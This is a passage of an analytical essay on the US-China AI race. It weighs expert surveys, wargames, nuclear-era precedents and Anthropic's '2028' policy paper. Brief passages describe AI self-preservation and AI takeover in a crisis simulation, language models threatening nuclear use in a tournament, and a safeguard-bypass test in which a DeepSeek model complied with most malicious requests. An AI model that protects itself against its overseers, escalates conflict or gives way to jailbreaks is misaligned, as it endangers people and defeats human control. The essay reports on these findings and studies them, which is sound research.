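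The whole panel seems to have worried less about competition than the specialists did. When everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most, from any field, competition wasn't among the five chosen most often. Those were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The specialists may understand the risk better, or they may care more about their own subject.

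With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competition fell by nearly 60%, to 7%, compared with falls of about 40% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and centralised power. The larger drop may not mean that racing is unusually easy to fix, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short. One panellist may have imagined safety tests before release, while another imagined a treaty between Washington and Beijing, which would remove much of the competition itself. Saeri and colleagues add that some measures may already have been under way, and that a high estimate has more room to fall.

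Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists the same five risks and reports that the chances "remained above 10%" with mitigation. That is wrong for competition and for false information. (Two other risks did stay above 10%, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment.)

### Companies, states and the missing war

Axios also describes the category more narrowly than the definition panellists saw, as competition to release the best models. That definition covered both AI developers and "state-like actors" that hurry to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. A panellist who had only OpenAI and Anthropic in mind could have given the same answer as one thinking of the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army, so we can't tell how much of the 16.6% relates to states.

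The definition is also too narrow for the race claim, because it only covers harm from unsafe AI systems. If China bombed an American data centre to avoid losing the race, the harm might not count, since the AI inside could be perfectly safe. If the winner used a reliable system to dominate everyone else, that would fit better under centralisation of power. The figure therefore includes commercial rivalry unrelated to China, but omits some of the worst things that rivalry with China might cause.

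The panel's written reasons do support a wider role for competition. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists named pressure to race and the advantages of moving first among the things that make the most severe risks possible. For example, a developer that restricts a dangerous ability loses customers to a rival that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution. Saeri and colleagues also point out that competition may lead developers to lobby for weaker rules. AI developers and governments, which the panel had given the most responsibility for preventing harm, could then fail together. Panellists put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failures at about 14%.

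Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that neither governments nor laboratories have much incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. His view fits the models, in which a team that slows down alone may lose. But it is his interpretation, and the panellists did not rate how well any particular treaty would work.

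Competition's 16.6% should not be added to the other percentages, because the same harm can fit several categories. Suppose a company releases a model early to beat a rival, and a terrorist group uses it to make a virus. One panellist might count the deaths under competition, another under weapons and a third under dangerous capabilities. MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures for this reason. All of the figures are also predictions by people whose forecasting record nobody has tested. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

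### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of a network of foreign-policy institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that respondents thought putting AI into military systems makes a great-power conflict more likely, through autonomous weapons that escape control, faster cyberattacks, and commanders who make mistakes because they have to decide too quickly.

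This is similar to the race claim, but the respondents thought military AI could lead to war, whereas the race claim is that rivalry between states makes harm from advanced AI more likely. The two might well reinforce each other. An army that fears falling behind may install a system before testing it properly, and the system may then misread a radar signal. But even a country that put AI into its weapons slowly and carefully could find that its generals had less time to think.

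Respondents also considered how various events would change AI development. Some 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would make AI governance more fragmented, and the same proportion thought it would concentrate the most advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal found the second answer a little surprising, since the two countries already compete fiercely. They suggest that a conflict would make both governments invest more and guard their discoveries more closely.

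Respondents most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the likeliest route to binding international rules, and Brandt and Segal think an outright conflict would make such an agreement impossible. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a treaty. CFR's shorter article about the results calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change", which goes beyond the survey's findings because respondents were judging what an accident would do if it happened.

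Even without a conflict, respondents expected governance to have little coherence in 2035, giving a median score of 29 on a scale where 100 meant fully coherent. They were split on whether only two or three actors (46%) or dozens (54%) would be able to build the most advanced AI by then, and only a tenth chose a score near the middle.

That split matters for the race because a decisive lead is much harder to keep if dozens of states and companies can build the same thing. Opinions also differed by age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Among the two younger groups combined, about 57% expected concentration. The survey as a whole had a small majority for the opposite view because it included many older respondents, who made up 41% of those who gave their age.

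A larger problem for questions about China is that about 84% of respondents were in North America and only 3% were in East Asia and the Pacific. Their answers mostly show how outsiders expect Beijing to behave in a crisis, and can't show whether Chinese experts see the same dangers. When respondents rated their own knowledge on a five-point scale, 73% gave themselves one of the top two scores for international relations, but only 39% did so for AI. Only 237 people answered every section, while 119 answered just the first two.

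### AGI and Taiwan in the same decade

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asked 447 strategists and forecasters about the world in 2036. The survey took place in November and December 2025. Its respondents were citizens of 72 countries, though about half were American and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report these answers:

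| Expected by 2036 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task" | 58% |
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% |
| A world war between great powers on several fronts | More than 40% |
| AI has a positive effect on global affairs overall | 56% |
| AI has a negative effect on global affairs overall | 32% |

These percentages are the shares of respondents who expected an event, not the probability that it will happen. People can reasonably say they expect anything they think is more likely than not, so the survey could show 100% if every respondent put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 55%, and zero if they all put it at 45%. The 58% therefore doesn't contradict LEAP's median expert, whose answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the two groups may well disagree too.

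The change over time is more informative than any single year's figure. The share expecting an attack on Taiwan rose from 50% two years before the latest survey to 65% one year before it, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 15% to 21% in the latest survey. Of those who expected a world war, 43%, or about 17% of all respondents, thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

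A war over Taiwan would affect AI whatever started it, because of the island's chip factories. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28% of respondents must have expected both AGI and an attack on Taiwan within the same ten years, since 58% and 70% add up to 128%. We don't know how, or whether, those respondents connected the two. They might believe that the approach of AGI will provoke China, that China will attack for reasons that predate AI, or that a war will delay AGI by cutting off the supply of chips.

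Markus Garlauskas, a former American intelligence official now at the Atlantic Council, noticed that many respondents who expected the United States to be the strongest military power in 2036 also expected China to attack Taiwan. He infers that they don't think military superiority alone would deter China. A large enough AI lead might deter China by making an attack hopeless, but respondents weren't asked about this.

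### Would researchers slow down?

In a survey reported in early November 2026, more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

About 35% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey already felt most hopeful about a slowdown. A majority for slowing would still be a large change, though an understandable one after the events of 2026. But feeling hopeful about a slowdown isn't the same as favouring one, and "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. The size of the change also depends on who was asked, since a majority of a thousand conference authors would mean much more than a majority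 of a safety group's mailing list.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because it suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating public debate with extreme promises and threats. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they believe theirs is the largest such survey. Karanam, a member of the team, gave *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". This doesn't conflict with the November result, because someone who worries mostly about fraud or lost jobs may still want AI companies to slow down.

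For the race between states, the most important detail is whether the slowdown is conditional. Imagine a hundred researchers with these views:

| View | Researchers |
|---|---|
| The United States should slow down whatever China does | 25 |
| It should slow down only if China does too | 35 |
| It should not slow down | 40 |

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, a pollster could truthfully report that 60% favoured slowing AI, or that 75% opposed the United States slowing down alone, depending on the question asked. The 35 people who held both views would be in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but a survey that asked only about slowing down would not identify them.

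In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In comments published with the statement, one signatory wrote that AI is close to surpassing the best people by almost every measure of intelligence, and another wanted the tools built before anyone needs them. A third thought the plan would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

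This is useful testimony because the signatories see the pressure in their jobs, but it isn't a survey. People who disagreed didn't sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures what proportion of employees hold this view. We also can't tell how strongly each signatory agrees with each sentence. An engineer may know very well that her company fears its competitors but have only a vague idea of what the Chinese government fears.

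### With rivalry and without it

Neither these surveys nor the published results from AI Impacts and LEAP include the same experts' estimates of the risk with and without great-power rivalry. The Delphi survey put the chance that competition causes a catastrophe at 16.6%, but ending the competition would reduce the risk by less than that, because some of those catastrophes would happen anyway. A company with no rivals could still release an unsafe system a year later through carelessness or greed.

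A better question would have to specify what "without rivalry" means, because the phrase could describe several situations. The United States and China might agree to inspect each other's laboratories, one might get so far ahead that the other gives up, or one might stop alone while the other continues. An expert could easily think that mutual inspections would make the world safer but that one country stopping alone would make it more dangerous.

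It should also separate speed from everything else. LEAP's fivefold difference in risk between rapid and slow progress leaves open how much rivalry speeds things up. Suppose a panellist gave these answers about the chance of a catastrophe by 2050:

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| Verified agreement | 2% | 6% | 20% | 2.8% |

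These numbers are all invented. In this example, rivalry adds 3.2 percentage points to the risk. If the agreement held but progress was as fast as in the race, the risk would be 4%, halfway between 2% and 6%. Speed therefore accounts for 1.2 points, and the other 2 come from what rivals do at any given speed, such as skipping tests or attacking each other. This breakdown could help a government choose policies. A limit on computing power might be enough if speed caused most of the harm, but otherwise inspections and a working phone line to Beijing might matter more.

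The same people should answer for both worlds, so that any tendency to exaggerate affects both answers, as with LEAP's fivefold ratio. LEAP's panel would be a sensible group to ask because it already includes specialists in both AI and international security.

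## Simulated AI races and the nuclear precedent

Survey respondents never have to act on their answers. Researchers have also put people into simulated AI races, where they choose between speed and caution while a rival does the same. This lets researchers observe behaviour instead of opinions, although the designers decide what behaviour is possible. The nuclear arms race was real, but it happened only once and involved a very different technology.

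### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, in 2018. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version in which eight players take the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and laboratory heads of Alphabet and Tencent.

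On each turn the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator resolves all the moves at once. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from regulating AI to spying on a rival. It also divides a limited supply of AI "talent" among research projects and rolls one die for each unit it assigns. Any talent or policy action that a team puts into safety can't help it get ahead.

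*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An interviewer asked the three senior facilitators structured questions about what they had seen. In their experience, racing destabilised the simulated world, and avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Weak cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Katzke and Futerman quote a further observation, that a state that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking first if no treaty already protects its independence.

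These are three people's impressions of games they ran, so we can't calculate from them how often races formed. Even a count would mean little, because the designers start every game in conditions that resemble a race. They also want the game to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so it has to include those risks.

Some games ended strangely. In an early free-form version, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a basic income that kept most people content, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and an AGI that informed sources were 25% to 75% confident was safe. The facilitators had encouraged unlikely events by telling players in the free-form games that, as a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something they gave only a 10% chance of happening.

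Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried to forecast how a conflict would turn out. Experts and novices both did very poorly when they only imagined themselves in each side's position, but groups that acted out the roles together came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Researchers could check those forecasts against real outcomes, which nobody can yet do for a race to AGI.

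### RAND's exercises and the AI 2027 game

RAND runs shorter exercises in which players play senior security officials advising the US president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one crisis. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion, roughly 1% of China's annual output, to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for help.

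The players' advice depended on what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

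The exercise is useful evidence that officials can react to the same news in opposite ways, but weak evidence about how a race would unfold. China's moonshot was written into the script, so no player could find out whether a reassuring message to Beijing would have stopped it.

RAND has at least repeated the format many times. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 or 14 players each time. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that players in another of the scenarios thought a successful response depended on work done before the crisis, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and writing a detailed plan.

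The AI Futures Project's exercise includes the AI as a player. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen people, in which each half-hour round covered a few months of the AI 2027 timetable. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that isn't evil but will protect itself if its survival conflicts with what is right for humanity.

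Someone who played two sessions of this exercise reported opposite outcomes. In one, a competent US president who was frightened of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders were the frightened and competent ones, but they had little to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the AIs won. Two sessions with different players prove very little. The designers had also chosen to start the second game about nine months before superintelligence, which left China hardly any time to bargain.

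### A race with 338 players

The closest thing to a laboratory test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

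Unsafe choices also added to a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the payoffs we can work out what two players would each earn on average if they made the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
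|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points |

At 90%, two reckless players lose nearly everything. Players still chose the unsafe option often, and about as often at 60% as at 90%. The results did not support what the researchers had predicted, which was that those groups would differ and that people with a greater taste for risk would be less safe.

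They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to play less safely, but the link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only barely (p = 0.048).

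The authors found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before we rely on them. Under the game's rules, a setback hurt only the player who had it, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment couldn't show whether competition makes people careless or people simply like to go fast. It could have done so if half of them had developed the technology alone. None of the games described here includes that comparison, and neither do the surveys. The results fit the formal prediction that rivals cut safety, but the players were strangers on a website, 44% of them South African, and they had far less to lose than a president does.

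### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* instead treats the original Manhattan Project as a warning.

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Hitler would get one first. President Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941. In June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, Hitler decided against a programme of his own. His officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that the reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

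The Americans didn't know this, so their early work is easy to defend. Fear of Germany doesn't explain the later work as well. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned the bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued. By then it had a staff, a budget that peaked at 0.4% of the country's output, and another enemy, Japan. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

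Belfield thinks the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the money would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He wonders whether international control would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He acknowledges that this is speculation. A bomb first built in the 1950s might instead have arrived during another war.

An AI project would probably be even harder to stop than the bomb project if its rival dropped out. The bomb had one customer, while AI companies sell to millions of people. If China gave up, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, so the end of great-power rivalry might slow AI less than the end of the German programme could have slowed the bomb. Manhattan Project scientists could also calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody knows how to do an equivalent safety calculation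 for a superintelligence.

### The missile gap and its correction

The missile build-up of the late 1950s, used earlier to illustrate Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, began with bad intelligence. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest, and possibly by 1959. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", though he had only four long-range missiles.

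Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, which now runs the AI exercises. In his first summer there he worked 70-hour weeks, reading secret studies. He and a colleague didn't join the pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. When Ellsberg learned the true number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961, years of his work lost their basis. The number also undermined the belief that Moscow was bent on conquest, since the Soviets had passed up their one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the American build-up forward by about five years.

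Correcting the mistake was also dangerous. In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech humiliated him. Belfield suggests that this helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also presents the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as an immediate response to it, but Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke.

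As with the missile gap, American intelligence overestimated the Soviet bomber force. In the mid-1950s it expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union only ever produced 93 of the model in question, and they couldn't reach the continental United States. But Belfield was looking for mistaken races, so his examples don't show how common they are. He also mentions that the Americans underestimated how quickly the Soviets would build their first atomic bomb. They expected it to take a decade, but with the help of spies it took four years.

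Some of this should be easier with AI, because anyone can test a publicly available Chinese model and measure how far behind it is, whereas nobody could test a Soviet missile. But a government still can't see what a rival has kept inside its laboratories, or what it intends. The intelligence report in RAND's exercise is about those things, and the players rightly asked how they could check it. People disagree about whether today's AI race is misperceived.

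### Accidents and false alarms

Nuclear rivals also endangered themselves by keeping their weapons ready for immediate use. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so each side feared losing its weapons before it could use them. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. One collided with a refuelling plane over Spain in 1966, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off, scattering plutonium near the village of Palomares. The United States ended the flights after another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard.

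False alarms were potentially worse. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

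None of these events caused a nuclear explosion, but that doesn't show the risk was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026, 77 years later, without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favors the lower annual risk by only a factor of two. President Kennedy, who had more information than most, later put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even.

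A government that expects to lose within weeks may rush to connect an AI system to its weapons or networks before anyone has tested it properly, just as the air force flew live bombs because it feared being caught on the ground. But an AI system, unlike a hydrogen bomb, could cause an accident by pursuing a goal that its makers never intended, and it could do so during development, before any army had it.

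AI might also take over part of Petrov's job. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, led opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. They readily threatened to use nuclear weapons but rarely chose all-out nuclear war. Across 21 matches, no model picked any of the conciliatory options, and when one backed down, it only became less aggressive. Petrov was judging a faulty warning, not trying to make an opponent back down, so the results don't show what a model would have done in his place, but they are a reason to keep people in that job.

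### What arms control could count

The first attempts to control nuclear weapons failed, which Belfield blames on both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust. The ideas behind later agreements came largely from a group of scholars at Harvard and MIT around 1961, several of whom went into government. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972. Later treaties added inspections, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. So even bitter enemies can agree to restrain themselves, but these two took 23 years from the first Soviet test to do so. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about its dates, governments have much less time than that.

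The 1972 US-Soviet arms agreement worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can't count copies of an AI model, which is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Data centres and advanced chips are easier to count, so a treaty could limit those. But the chips that train a dangerous model also run hospital software and search engines, so a government that gave them up would lose these civilian uses too.

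Biological weapons are a closer match, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both powers signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors, so Moscow had no way to check American compliance. Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

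Even inspectors with full access to an AI system might not be able to reassure a rival country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which two countries sign an arms-control agreement and then each use an AI model to help make military decisions. An inspector could confirm that a missile was in its silo and had no warhead, but no method yet exists for verifying that an AI model wouldn't catastrophically escalate a crisis.

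## Anthropic's case for an American lead, and the replies

If a rival's promises about AI are hard to check, a government might prefer to stay far enough ahead that a broken promise matters less. The fullest recent argument for this is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two versions of the year 2028. In both, AI has become the equal of a "country of geniuses in a data center", but Chinese models trail American ones by a different margin in each.

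Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict. That is a reason to check its numbers, and other people have tried to estimate most of them.

### Two versions of 2028

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When an American company releases a model with a striking new ability, no Chinese company can match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does and sells cheap models and data centres to poorer countries, while its hackers get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself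 leaves American models slightly ahead, so the gap is close to the present one.

Anthropic's plan depends mainly on chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too little computing power, and that clever methods can't fully make up for the shortage because researchers need chips to discover those methods. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

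Chinese companies have kept up anyway, and Anthropic blames two loopholes. Some companies smuggle chips or rent them in South-East Asia. They can rent them because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to such use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

The other loophole is *distillation*, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found increasingly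 sophisticated uses of American models' output.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and thinks the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China.

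The best-documented estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference.

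Estimates in percentages look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Caixin Global (2026) had already reported 2.7% in April, from Stanford University's AI Index, so these percentages can't all be measuring the same thing.

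A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be real, because a score can't go above 100%. CAISI's own results show this:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
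| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI combines the tests into one scale, on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On a task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a gap of nine percentage points. Because the same difference in ability looks smaller on easier tasks, someone could make China appear to have caught up by choosing tests on which both countries' models score close to 100%.

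Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. The gap looks longer when counted from the weaker one, which usually came out earlier, and shorter when counted from the stronger one. All these estimates also cover only released models, although companies use their best ones internally first.

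Suppose the American lead in May 2026 was CAISI's eight months. For Anthropic's plan to produce a 12-month lead by May 2028, Chinese developers could make no more than 20 months' worth of American progress in those two years, or 83% of the American pace. For a 24-month lead, they could make no more than eight months' worth, or a third of the American pace. A 12-month lead seems plausible if the controls work, but 24 months is well beyond any gap that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

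### Why a year might be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out much of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AIs doing AI research could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that a country one to three years ahead at that point might have as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety also depended on the size of the lead. He thought a country two months ahead would have no time for precautions, while one two years ahead could use part of its lead to work on alignment. He expected the US government to take charge of the work, as it had with the atomic bomb, whereas Anthropic's version leaves it with private companies. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was closer to Anthropic's version. It called for an "entente" of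 democracies that would keep advanced chips from their adversaries.

A brief lead matters more when AI improves quickly. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every 3.6. If the follower improves at the same rate as the leader, the leader's time horizon is longer by these factors:

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
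|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

The table shows only how the gap widens, because a model that can work a hundred times as long on its own isn't a hundred times as powerful. The gap would widen further in an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that superintelligence would follow a superhuman coder by about a year. On that estimate, a country 12 months behind would have AI that could only just replace programmers when its rival had superintelligence.

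The argument is much weaker if AGI comes later. If it arrives around 2050, as LEAP's median expert expects (assuming it comes this century), an eight-month lead in 2026 is almost no guide to who will be ahead then. Very short timelines also weaken Anthropic's argument, for a different reason. Chinese companies will keep the chips they already have, so new controls would take time to slow them down. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, the American lead at that point will probably be close to the present one, whatever Congress does.

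### What a lead could buy

Anthropic gives several reasons why a larger American lead would make AI safer. Companies that are nearly level feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments that fear falling behind are reluctant to regulate. A leader would also have more influence over Chinese practice, which Anthropic considers worse. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, the files that make up a model, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

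There is already one good example of a lead making people safer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to selected partners instead of the public. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In July, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Defenders therefore had at least three months to repair software before a comparable Chinese model appeared. If Moonshot had built such a model first and published its weights, they might have had no time to prepare.

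In that case Anthropic chose to use its lead for safety, and nothing in its plan would make anyone do so again. The paper recommends stricter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI, none of which would slow the leader down. In its hopeful scenario several American companies still compete at the frontier. A company that is 18 months ahead of China and one month ahead of an American competitor can't stop for a year of testing unless its competitor stops too. (The formal models of races have the same problem, and in some of them a moderate lead also makes the follower more reckless.)

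The claim that China would negotiate more readily if it were behind is also doubtful. The United States failed to get an agreement on nuclear weapons while it alone had them, and the first limits came only when the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. Stalin's distrust may explain part of this, but the example hardly supports the idea that a commanding lead makes the other side more willing to negotiate.

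### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. A government races because it believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is true, the same power makes a rival more likely to attack first, an escaped system harder to stop and a coup at home easier. If it is false, losing the race would be bearable. Either way, they argue, racing is a poor way to make a country secure. They call this the Manhattan Trap, after the Manhattan Project.

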